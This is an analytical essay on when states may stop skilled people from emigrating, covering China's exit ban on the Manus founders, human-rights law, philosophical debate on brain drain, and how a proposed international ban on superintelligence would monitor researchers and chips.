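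By then the founders, the technology and the headquarters were outside China. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing, and they went back. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) adds that they could travel within China. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter.

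In April the government blocked the sale. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of their data "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

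The exit ban probably worked as leverage, because the state could hold two people who had sold something it could not otherwise reach. The ban can hardly have kept the knowledge in China, since Meta had already owned the company for almost three months when officials imposed it. China also had other ways to pressure Meta, so it is uncertain how much this leverage contributed.

Other Chinese companies had tried to escape official scrutiny by moving to Singapore. Fortune (2026) cites TikTok and the clothing company Shein, and says the move worked for neither. After the Manus case, a founder who wants to stay out of the government's reach has to move earlier, and may be wise to avoid returning to China for meetings.

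### The border rules of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 China announced a regulation, effective 15 September, that put some of its power to stop travellers into writing. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) reproduces the text in Chinese and English. Its one article on travel bans for Chinese citizens lists three grounds.

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
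|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Crimes or other unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A ministry or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another ministry | No fixed term |

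The technology ground is the only one of the three that has no time limit and the only one based on harm that "may" happen. The authority must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to challenge it. But it does not have to do so if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and it could easily say that about most cases involving sensitive technology.

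Song and Guan (2026), two Chinese lawyers, read the regulation as letting the state use the technology ground only against someone who has broken a rule, never just because of the person's occupation or employer. They also say it creates no general duty to get approval before leaving. If they are right, the regulation cannot be the legal basis for the travel approvals that Bloomberg described, which apply to people because of their work and whom they married. Those approvals would have to rest on other rules or on informal pressure through employers.

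Others think the regulation gives officials more freedom to stop people from leaving. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese organisation that advises exporters, says the article provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. He expected outsiders to learn what the rules mean only from how the state applies them. The commerce ministry can also widen the grounds for bans without amending the regulation, by adding technologies to its export control lists.

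Many ordinary people were alarmed. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, replied that the rules were aimed at cross-border lawbreaking, not at the general public travelling abroad lawfully. This is probably true for most travellers, but it is less comforting for an engineer who is unsure whether a talk at a foreign conference counts as exporting technology, or for critics, since China has also used exit bans against them.

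None of these Chinese measures serves restraint. The government wants China to develop AI faster than its rivals, and it restricts the people who can help it do so. The Manus founders got into trouble for selling a technology to an American company, not for building it.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Who it covers | How knowledge still gets out | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
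| British artisan laws, 1719–1824 | Skilled workers in many trades | Disguise, false oaths, smuggled machines | Could lose property and nationality |
| ISTC grants, from 1994 | Former Soviet weapons scientists who apply | Teaching foreigners, recruiters who pay more | None |
| US rule, since 2022 | All Americans, for one kind of work | Foreigners with the same skills, a change of nationality | Some jobs |
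| Taiwan's approvals, under a 2022 law | People on publicly funded critical projects | Meetings in other countries, private projects | Needs permission to visit China |
| China's reported approvals, 2026 | Leading AI and chip staff, some families | Messages, departures early in a career | Needs permission for any trip abroad |
| China's exit bans for technology offences, since September 2026 | People accused of breaking trade rules | Messages, people who never return | No foreign travel, for an open-ended period |

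The grants don't restrict anyone's freedom, but they work less well the more valuable the knowledge is. A government cannot tell who would leave, so it has to pay everyone, while a recruiter pays only the people he wants. Paying 1,000 researchers $20,000 each costs $20 million a year. A foreign laboratory that needs five of them can offer $500,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. Matching that offer for all 1,000 would cost the government $500 million a year. Grants therefore work best when most experts would rather stay and need only a decent living, as seems to have been true in Russia.

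A limit on work restricts liberty more than a grant does, but usually less than a travel ban. The researcher can visit her sister abroad, or emigrate and teach mathematics, as long as she does not build the banned technology. But it is hard to find out what she does in a foreign laboratory, especially if the government there wants her to build the technology. The US rule works partly because American companies and their suppliers could lose a lot by breaking it. A small country enforcing such a limit would have much less power over a foreign employer, unless a treaty had banned the research there too.

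Travel bans are easier to enforce, since a border guard needs only a list of names. But they restrict everyone who might misuse a trip, including the great majority who wouldn't, and they do little to stop people from sending what they know in messages. The case for a ban is strongest when the knowledge is hard to write down, few people have it, and a single departure could do great harm. Chinese AI fits this description only partly. Much of the work is code and data that fit on a laptop, although knowing how to run a large training project is harder to write down.

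A society that banned a technology would have less to offer its specialists than China offers its AI specialists, who have well-paid work and high status at home. The ban would leave them in the position of Soviet weapons scientists in 1992. The society would therefore need something like the ISTC from the first day of the ban, and ideally a related field in which these specialists could use most of their skills.

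If a society stops work on a technology, its secrets would age because nobody at home adds to the knowledge. In China and Taiwan, by contrast, engineers learn something new every year that rivals would like to know, so the restrictions have no natural end. If half of what a society's experts know and foreigners don't became public or obsolete every two years, only a sixteenth would be left after eight years, and the state could let most of the experts travel freely well before then. Waiting would not help with a technology that stays dangerous when it is old. The design of a 1945 atomic bomb is obsolete by military standards, but a bomb built from it could still destroy a city.

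## When a state may stop people from leaving

The Manus founders and Britain's craftsmen wanted to leave their countries, which most governments have now promised to allow. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948, gives everyone "the right to leave any country, including his own". But the right has exceptions, and philosophers disagree about how wide they should be. A society that stopped people from leaving to protect a technology ban would have to show that one of these exceptions applied.

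### The right to leave and its limits

While delegates were drafting the declaration, the Soviet representative argued that all movement across borders had to follow the laws of the country concerned. This would have let any government remove the right through its own laws. Silverstein's 1974 law article *Emigration* quotes Haiti's delegate, who answered, "The world belongs to all mankind." Most countries sided with Haiti. However, Article 29 lets states limit the declaration's rights in order to protect other people's rights, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society.

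The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, unlike the declaration, is a treaty, and more than 170 states have joined it. Article 12 repeats the freedom to leave and allows restrictions only to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. A restriction must also have a basis in law, be necessary for one of these purposes and respect the covenant's other rights.

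The main guide to these conditions is *General Comment No. 27* (1999) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the covenant. Suppose a government wants to keep nurses in the country for five years to protect public health. Under the committee's tests, it must show that keeping them would relieve the shortage, that nothing less intrusive would do so, and that five years is proportionate to the harm. The law must use precise criteria so that officials cannot decide as they please. A nurse who objects should get reasons and a quick decision.

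The committee was stricter about secrets than many governments are. It wrote that a state may not stop people from leaving "merely" because they hold state secrets. Silverstein describes a hypothetical Soviet chemist who wants to join his sister in Israel. Officials refuse to let him go, partly because he advised on a sensitive research project eight years earlier. To meet the committee's tests, they would have to show that his departure would still do harm and that no milder measure could prevent it. A government that restrains technology would have to show the same about any researcher it stopped from leaving.

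The factory owner has the same right to leave as anyone else, but her right to take her money with her is less well protected. In *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, Sam observes that states generally let capital leave because it is the custom, and that international law does not seem to require them to.

The committee cannot force a state to follow its reading of the covenant. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

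### Brock, Blake and the duty to stay

In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), the philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake disagree about whether a poor country may hold back its skilled workers. Brock's argument concerns a legitimate government that is honestly trying to meet its people's basic needs and can afford to train only a few nurses a year.

1. When skilled people leave such a country, those who stay lose care, tax revenue and people who could have built better institutions.
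2. Someone who accepts scarce training at public expense, knowing what it is for, owes something in return.
3. A short period of service, such as a year, or a tax on those who leave is a fair way to repay it.
4. So the state may require one or the other, provided that it announced the terms before the training began.

Blake accepts that emigrants may have moral obligations to the people they leave, but denies that the state may enforce them by closing the border. In his view, a country has no right to stop an emigrant from forming a relationship with another country that is willing to have her. He also thinks that making her stay gives her an unfair share of the work of ending poverty. He asks why a poor country may keep its own doctors if it may not kidnap foreign ones.

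Oberman (2016), in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, thinks that both of them neglect the best justification, which is an emergency. Governments may quarantine people in an epidemic without denying that they have a right to move about. For holding back skilled workers, Oberman sets five conditions:

1. **Necessity:** there is convincing evidence that only the restriction can prevent a severe cost.
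2. **Efficacy:** there is convincing evidence that it will work.
3. **Proportionality:** the restriction is not too harsh for the cost it prevents.
4. **Duty to assist:** the workers owe help to their compatriots.
5. **Duty to stay:** they cannot give enough help from abroad, and they have a decent life at home.

Oberman rejects Brock's comparison of a service requirement to waiting one's turn to leave an aeroplane. A queue gets everyone out faster, but compulsory service makes some people stay for the good of others. He also rejects Blake's comparison with kidnapping, because most people's family and friends live in their own country, so forcing a doctor to move abroad is usually worse for her than forcing her to stay. Still, he doubts that many real restrictions would meet his conditions. Emigrants send money home, and the hope of leaving encourages others to train, so economists disagree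 about when skilled emigration does harm.

Blake (2016), in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, replies that a moral duty is not enough to justify coercion. People may have a duty to give to charity or to consider the environment when they choose lunch, but that does not mean the police should enforce these duties. Being sure that cheeseburgers are wrong does not entitle someone to ban them. The state must give the people it coerces a reason they could accept as individuals with their own lives to lead, and Blake does not think their usefulness to others is such a reason.

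His objection is even stronger in a country that restrains a technology, because residents may disagree about the ban itself. A nurse who voted against the ban could say that his neighbours chose the shortage they now want him to relieve.

Oberman grants that the Berlin Wall may have been necessary to keep East Germany functioning, but he argues that the Wall was unnecessary because the regime itself was. Likewise, if nurses are leaving because a technology ban keeps their wages low, the government could lift the ban instead of closing the border. A restriction on nurses can therefore meet Oberman's first condition only if the ban itself prevents a severe harm.

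### If states may keep people out, may they keep them in?

Most governments restrict immigration but let people emigrate. The political theorist Lea Ypi questioned this combination in a 2008 article. If a rich country may keep a nurse out to protect its own workers, a poor country seems to have at least as good a reason to keep him in to protect its patients. And if his freedom matters more than the patients' needs, it should also matter more than the wages of workers in the rich country. Consistency alone does not show whether states should restrict both immigration and emigration or neither.

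Oberman compares two women. Hasma has scarce skills, and her poor country delays her departure for two years to prevent severe harm to her compatriots. Nazma has no scarce skills and would harm nobody by moving, but every country she wants to enter refuses her for life. Oberman thinks Nazma plainly has the stronger complaint. Blake answers that states can have a right to refuse entry even to someone who badly wants to come in, just as Oberman would not have to let Blake into his house if Blake fell in love with a painting on the wall.

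Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, imagines that Canada lawfully absorbs the United States and then forbids emigration. Canadians could go to many more places than before, yet the exit ban seems no less objectionable. Sharp concludes that people have a special interest in being able to leave the state that rules them. Even a decent state gives some people power over others, and an open border makes this inequality easier to escape.

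This is a good reason for a society that restrains technology to let dissenters leave. It is also a reason for other countries to admit them, since a right to leave is of little use to someone no country will accept.

### Charging emigrants before or after they leave

A government that does not want to stop a nurse from leaving may still want money from him. In *Expatriation and duties to compatriots*, Bertram (2016) asks whether someone who has a duty to support the worst-off members of society can escape it just by moving abroad. He says the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve this puzzle.

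In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their education. According to Silverstein, an ordinary university graduate owed $14,400 and someone with the equivalent of a doctorate $26,400. An exit visa cost another $480, ten times as much as in 1969, and giving up Soviet citizenship cost $600. The education charge for a graduate came to more than seven years' average pay, so few people could leave without help from abroad. The Soviet government stopped collecting the education charge in 1973, while the US Congress was considering whether to make trade depend on free emigration.

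Silverstein thought the amounts charged for leaving might well reflect what the education had cost. One estimate put the cost of schooling from primary school through university at about $21,000 in the United States and $13,500 in Israel. A charge can therefore match the cost of a person's education and still stop them from leaving. Silverstein objected to making new demands for past services, since the students had not agreed to these terms. Brock's scheme avoids this problem by announcing the terms in advance.

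At about the same time, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing what skilled emigrants from poor countries earned abroad, for perhaps ten years, and giving the revenue to the countries they had left. Suppose the nurse earns $20,000 at home and $50,000 abroad, and the tax is 10%. He pays $5,000 a year and is still $25,000 a year better off than at home, before other taxes and living costs. Over ten years he pays $50,000, which is two and a half years' wages at home. If he had to pay that sum before leaving, he would probably have to stay. Under Bhagwati's tax, he also owes nothing in a year when he has no work.

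The political theorist Anna Stilz similarly argues that states should generally not physically prevent people from leaving, but may keep taxing emigrants so that they cannot escape their obligations to compatriots. *Skilled Migration*, a critique of Bhagwati's proposal, argues that no tax is necessary because the right to emigrate and social justice do not conflict.

Sam would let a legitimate state tax its emigrants to recover large losses that their departure unjustly caused, and restrict emigration only if the tax failed. The threat of restrictions alone would give countries that wanted the immigrants a reason to help collect the tax. This might work, but one government would be threatening nurses' freedom to leave in order to put pressure on another.

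Collecting the tax without foreign help can also be coercive. Eritrea charges citizens abroad 2% of their income and has refused consular services to those who do not pay. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but they can end the obligation by giving up their citizenship, though some must pay an exit tax.

### Leaving a strict community

Liberals who would reject a national ban on cars or televisions often tolerate one in a religious community, because its members can leave. Robert Nozick based his utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on this freedom to leave. He imagined many communities living by different rules under a state that did little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. A community could impose any rules, however strict, on adults who had chosen to live there and were free to go. Children had not chosen it, so Nozick thought someone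 had to make sure they learned about the alternatives.

Chandran Kukathas defends an even more tolerant view. He thinks the state should not reform illiberal communities as long as their members may leave, and that people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. But he adds that there must be a wider society willing to take in those who leave.

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied that a formal right to leave may be no use to the people who most need it. Some communities give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off early and teach them to depend on men. A woman of 30 may then have no qualifications, no money of her own and children she would have to leave behind. She is legally free to go, but much less likely to be able to than her brother.

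The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) concerned what people lose when they leave a community. The Hutterites are a Christian group who own their farms and other property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church, and the men sued for a share of what they had helped to build. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them because they had accepted the colony's rules, under which anyone who left or was expelled took nothing. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church could not take that freedom away by making members give up everything they had.

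Both sides had a point. If every departing member could claim a share, a few departures might force the colony to sell its land, ending communal life for those who wanted it. But a man who had worked there for 20 years without wages could not pay the first month's rent in town. A modest payment, enough to live on while he looked for work, would have let him leave without breaking up the colony.

A similar minimum would help a country that restrains a technology. A cost of leaving becomes a barrier when an ordinary person cannot both pay it and start a decent life elsewhere. A fee of $2,000 might stop a nurse who has saved $5,000 and needs $4,000 for the journey and a foreign nursing licence, but it would hardly affect the factory owner. The ban itself may also create a barrier if foreign hospitals rely on machines that the nurse has never been allowed to use. The government could reduce this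 barrier by paying for courses abroad, although some nurses would not come back.

The comparison with a religious colony also shows that closing the border would weaken the majority's case for a ban in a restraining society. The majority could no longer tell opponents that they are free to live elsewhere, though Sharp warns against treating even those who stay when the border is open as having consented, since emigrating is often too great a burden.

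### The nurse, the factory owner and the researcher

None of these writers was discussing technology bans, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply.

| Position | Nurse | Factory owner | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock | May owe brief service or a tax, if the country is poor and he knew the terms | May owe a tax | May owe service for her training, but it would not have to last as long as the danger |
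| Blake | May leave | May leave | May leave, except in an extreme emergency |
| Stilz | May leave, but may owe tax afterwards | The same | May leave, and a tax would not reduce the danger |
| Ypi | May stay or go on the same terms as states apply to immigrants | The same | The same |
| Oberman | May have to stay for a time in a severe shortage | May almost always leave, since the state can restrict her money instead | May have to stay if the danger is well proven and nothing milder works |
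| Sam | Tax first, restriction only if the tax fails | The same | A tax could not make good the harm, so restriction is easier to justify |

The factory owner's case is closest to one in Sam's earlier dissertation, *The Right of Exit* (2021). Sam imagines Texan oil magnates who renounce their American citizenship after an elected president raises their taxes and tightens environmental rules. They seem to hope that the threat will make the government back down. The factory owner could use the same threat against a technology ban. A limit or tax on what she can take with her would be enough to remove her power to blackmail the voters, so the state would not need to keep her in the country.

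The nurse's case is harder because a country can bear the loss of any one nurse. Silverstein remarks that almost any individual is expendable and that the harm comes when large numbers leave, so he would let a government consider everyone with similar skills who wants to go. The Human Rights Committee requires a restriction to be necessary in each individual case. This is difficult to show for one nurse among thousands, but easier for a researcher who is one of five people able to finish a dangerous design.

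### Danger to everyone and the length of an emergency

Suppose that stopping 100 nurses from emigrating for a year prevents 20 deaths. Suppose a researcher who emigrates has a one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause a disaster that kills 100 million people. Her departure would then lead to 100 deaths on average, so stopping her would prevent five times as many deaths, on average, as stopping all the nurses.

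The researcher would also find it harder than the nurse to object to being made to stay. Blake denies that the state may force the nurse to stay and help people. But the aim in the researcher's case is to stop her from endangering people, and Blake accepts that the state may protect people's bodies from attack, since everyone has a body to protect. The people in danger include foreigners, and the covenant's exception for "the rights and freedoms of others" is not limited to compatriots.

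A danger to everyone can therefore justify more restriction than a shortage of doctors does, but it is much harder to prove. A health ministry can count untreated patients, but nobody can check a one-in-a-million estimate against past disasters if there have been none. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the researcher's departure would cause one death on average instead of 100. The benefit of stopping her from leaving also shrinks if foreign scientists would soon make the same discovery. Since she has done nothing wrong, the government should first try punishing the banned work, wherever she does it, and monitoring the few materials or machines it requires.

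Even a justified restriction should end. A quarantine lasts until the infected person is no longer contagious. A shortage of nurses can excuse a restriction for about as long as it takes to train new ones. After that, the government is making the same nurses bear the burden of its failure to train or reward enough others. A restriction that lasts as long as a permanent technology ban is not an emergency measure, so the argument for quarantine cannot justify it. If the danger is permanent, the government needs a different argument for a lasting limit on liberty.

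Silverstein wanted every restriction to expire automatically on a set date. He argued that a restriction with no end date tends to outlast its purpose because somebody has to act to abolish it. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that parliament wants to repeal a restriction, a 70% chance that it wants to keep it and a 20% chance that it cannot agree. The restriction then has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of lasting ten years if it has no end date, and a 3% chance (0.7^10) if it expires each year unless parliament renews it.

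The model assumes that members of parliament think about each renewal. Egypt's parliament repeatedly extended a state of emergency that lasted from 1981 to 2012.

### How governments use exit bans against critics

At least 55 governments restrict movement to punish or control people they see as opponents or threats, according to *No Way In or Out*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House (Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia, 2024). The figure includes governments that revoke citizenship or refuse consular services to people already abroad, so not all 55 stop people from leaving. At least 40 ban people from leaving or returning, and at least 38 withhold or cancel documents such as passports.

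These numbers show that political misuse is common, but not that it grew out of narrower powers. China offers better evidence of growth. By 2023 at least 15 Chinese laws allowed exit bans, according to the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023) reports the group's finding that five of them were new or amended since 2018. Court cases that mentioned exit bans increased eightfold between 2016 and 2020, though this is only a rough guide to the number of bans because some cases may be ordinary debt disputes. A counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 lets officials stop any citizen from leaving who they believe may harm national security once abroad. The law came three years before China's rules on technology offences, and police were already harassing human rights lawyers and outspoken scholars.

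Restrictions also spread to relatives. The Saudi activist Abdullah Alaoudh told Freedom House that 19 members of his family were under unofficial travel bans. Nicaragua's government gives bus companies and airlines lists of people who may not travel.

Defenders of limited exit powers reply that courts can keep them narrow. During the Cold War, the US State Department refused passports to suspected communists. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 and 1964 that neither belonging to a communist organization nor refusing to sign a statement about membership was enough to stop someone from travelling. In 1967 India's Supreme Court ruled that the government could refuse a passport only if a law allowed it to. Parliament then passed such a law, with written grounds for refusal and a right of appeal.

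India also shows how a government can get round its courts. In October 2022 officials stopped Sanna Irshad Mattoo, a photojournalist from Kashmir, from flying to the United States to collect a Pulitzer Prize. Other journalists suspect that they are on an unofficial no-fly list, and one told Freedom House that asking at a series of government offices had produced no explanation. A ban is hard to appeal against when officials do not acknowledge it. A government can also ignore a ban's end date. A Saudi court's travel ban on the women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul expired after almost three years, but the government still did not let her leave.

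Courts and time limits work best where the government obeys judges and must put every ban on leaving in writing. A democracy that restrained a technology could also require a judge to approve each ban before it takes effect, since a later ruling may come too late. Turkey cancelled the passports of three academics in 2016 after they signed a petition for peace. The European Court of Human Rights did not rule in their favour until March 2023.

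## Whether worldwide restraint removes the need for exit restrictions

If every country keeps the same ban, a government has much less reason to stop people from leaving, because they cannot reach the banned technology anywhere else. A nurse might still emigrate for better pay, but no foreign hospital would have grown rich from the technology. A factory owner would find the same machines illegal in every country. A researcher could move abroad, but no lawful laboratory would pay her to finish a dangerous design.

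The ban cannot fully remove the danger from the researcher's knowledge, because some people break the law. In the earlier example of 1,000 experts, there was a 63% chance that at least one would pass the knowledge to someone who used it. If a worldwide ban leaves so few buyers that each expert's chance of doing so falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the overall chance falls to about 10%. A country acting alone would have to stop 900 of the 1,000 from leaving to reduce the risk as much.

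But under a worldwide ban, people who object can still travel but have nowhere to live under different rules. Irish women could go to England, and Kukathas tolerated strict communities partly because a wider society would take in those who left. A worldwide ban leaves no wider society, unless people can one day leave Earth. It is also harder to judge. If foreign hospitals can cure the nurse's daughter, he knows what the ban denies her. If no hospital may develop the cure, he may never learn that one was possible, so a bad ban could last as long as a good one.

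How much freedom people lose depends on how much the ban covers. A treaty on one technology leaves countries free to differ in taxes, schools and religion, and most emigrants leave for reasons like these.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and try to bring in every other country. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote.

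The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Training with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, a limit slightly below what developers used for some leading models in 2025. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller projects would need no permission. People could still use existing models, so hospitals would keep the AI they had when the agreement took effect.

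A limit on computation alone would not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The draft uses an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do work that takes 432 today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. It allows work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis.

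### Registered chips as a limit on moving capital

Suppose the factory owner has put her money into a data centre with 1,000 advanced AI chips. The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price per chip, hers are worth about $31 million. She would have to keep them at a declared site where inspectors can check how they are used, but she would still own them and could still earn money by running existing models.

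But to move the chips, even to another site in the same country, she would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the coalition's technical body. That body would normally approve a transfer to another member country and refuse one to a country outside the agreement. The rule is therefore a capital control on a single kind of asset. Britain and Iceland restricted almost all the wealth an owner might send abroad, but the factory owner could sell her chips to a buyer in a member country and take the money anywhere.

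People would evade this capital control, as they do others. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export rules. Those chips would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion at 2025 prices. A chip is easier to hide than a factory, though a large data centre is not, because it uses as much power as a small city.

The draft also makes it expensive for a country to leave the agreement. A government that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice. During that year it must hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or destroy them under supervision. This resembles a 100% exit tax on the state assets that matter most.

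### What the draft would do to researchers who move

No article of the draft stops researchers from emigrating. If a researcher moves from one member country to another, her new government must forbid the same work as her old one, and neither may fund, host, teach or publish it. Her move makes little difference to safety if both governments enforce the rules.

The draft would also let governments monitor her in other ways. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, with the researcher's own government observing to prevent abuse. The coalition could track where these people work and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned ones. Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC's payments to Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent, and suggest that incentives could complement penalties.

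The clearest rule on movement helps people leave. Governments may not punish whistleblowers by restricting their movement, and must offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. If the researcher discovers a secret project, the rule gives her a stronger right to go abroad than most current laws do.

The draft agreement does not cover what a government should do if a researcher wants to move to a country outside the agreement. Members must prevent banned research within their jurisdiction and must not assist it elsewhere, so a nervous government might decide that it has to ban her from traveling. The draft would prohibit such a ban only for whistleblowers.

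### What it would take to check on researchers

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the advances behind two leading models. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small groups of chips, so inspectors would have to watch people as well.

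He lists 28 possible measures without endorsing them all, and some would intrude a great deal on researchers' lives:

- Officials could search homes, files and computers with a warrant from an international judge.
- Employers could have to run monitoring software on work devices, under the eyes of inspectors.
- Researchers could have to work in secure rooms without their own phones or laptops.
- They could have to register their plans before starting controlled work and submit the results for review before publishing.
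- Undercover agents could try to recruit them for fake secret projects.
- Interviewers could use lie detectors.

The last of these shows how such checks can burden innocent people. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 10,000 researchers are cheating, and a lie detector catches 80% of cheats but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 8 cheats and 999 innocent researchers. Scher notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, and he ranks them well below whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He also warns that governments could misuse some measures for political repression.

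The checks would affect few people at first. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. The larger figure is about one in 115,000 people worldwide. Extending the checks to everyone at the main chip companies would cover about a million people.

Most researchers would probably obey the law without such checks, because they want legal jobs. Scher guesses that effort on the banned research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer human experts and depends mainly on chips and a copy of a capable model, so stopping researchers at the border would achieve little.

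### How long the checks could stay narrow

In an essay on restraining AI, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was expressing his own views, calculates how long a secret project would take to catch up with a leader that stands still. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

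If the ban cut research effort to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, those times would grow to about 22 and 44 years. Progress might slow less, since the researchers who kept working would be the most determined and AI might do much of the work.

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, by controlling chips. He is much less hopeful about bans lasting decades. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret research, governments would need surveillance that he finds far more frightening than inspections of data centres.

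Scher and colleagues see the same danger and cite it as a reason to ban research early. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

Opponents of an open-ended pause add that a country would gain a lot by breaking it. Governments have failed for decades to get rid of tax havens because a small country can profit by undercutting the others, and a country that broke an AI ban might profit far more. These opponents expect that only something like a world government with intrusive surveillance could sustain a pause for many decades. One reply is that people would give up the pause before they accepted a police state. If both the objection and the reply are right, a very long pause would probably fail rather than end in tyranny, which is a less alarming conclusion.

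### Bostrom's case for strong policing

Some dangers might justify even very intrusive policing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. His "vulnerable world" hypothesis generalises from such cases. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on his paper, defines it as the claim that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has limited ability to govern itself, and people have very diverse motives.

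The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies: restricting technological development, reducing the range of motives among people able to do harm, creating extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

If a bomb that could destroy a city were easy to make, closing a border would not help. A resident could use one at home, and foreigners could use one elsewhere. Governments everywhere would have to watch everyone, whether or not borders were open, so people could be free to move and still have very little freedom otherwise.

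Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the world is not vulnerable, though he does not claim to have shown that it is. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of him, quotes his view that the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. The reader adds that Bostrom also discusses the risks of both.

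Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, and that strong policing would halve the risk of destruction if it is. The policing then lowers the risk of destruction by 5 percentage points. If it also creates a 5% risk of a lasting world tyranny, someone who thinks the tyranny would be as bad as destruction has no reason to prefer either course. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad should accept the policing. Nobody knows these numbers well, but the example shows why a person can take the danger Bostrom describes seriously and still oppose his remedies.

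### A world with no outside

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) is mainly concerned with the risk of tyranny. To last, a totalitarian state has to find new leaders who will not relax its rule. Econlib (2005) quotes his explanation of why this is difficult. As long as freer countries exist, the state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind its rivals, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and could shut out such influences for good.

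Econlib (2008) gives his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits this is guesswork. He also thinks that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

A world state would not get the kind of warning that departures gave East Germany in 1953, and its citizens would have no freer neighbour to escape to or compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* names three dangers, each more serious but less likely than the one before: a loss of diversity and competition, the loss of emigration, and global despotism.

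A weaker form of Caplan's argument applies to a treaty on one technology, even though such a treaty is much less than a world government. If every country stops developing the most powerful technology, a dictatorship that cuts itself off from foreign ideas will fall behind more slowly, so it will lose less by isolating itself.

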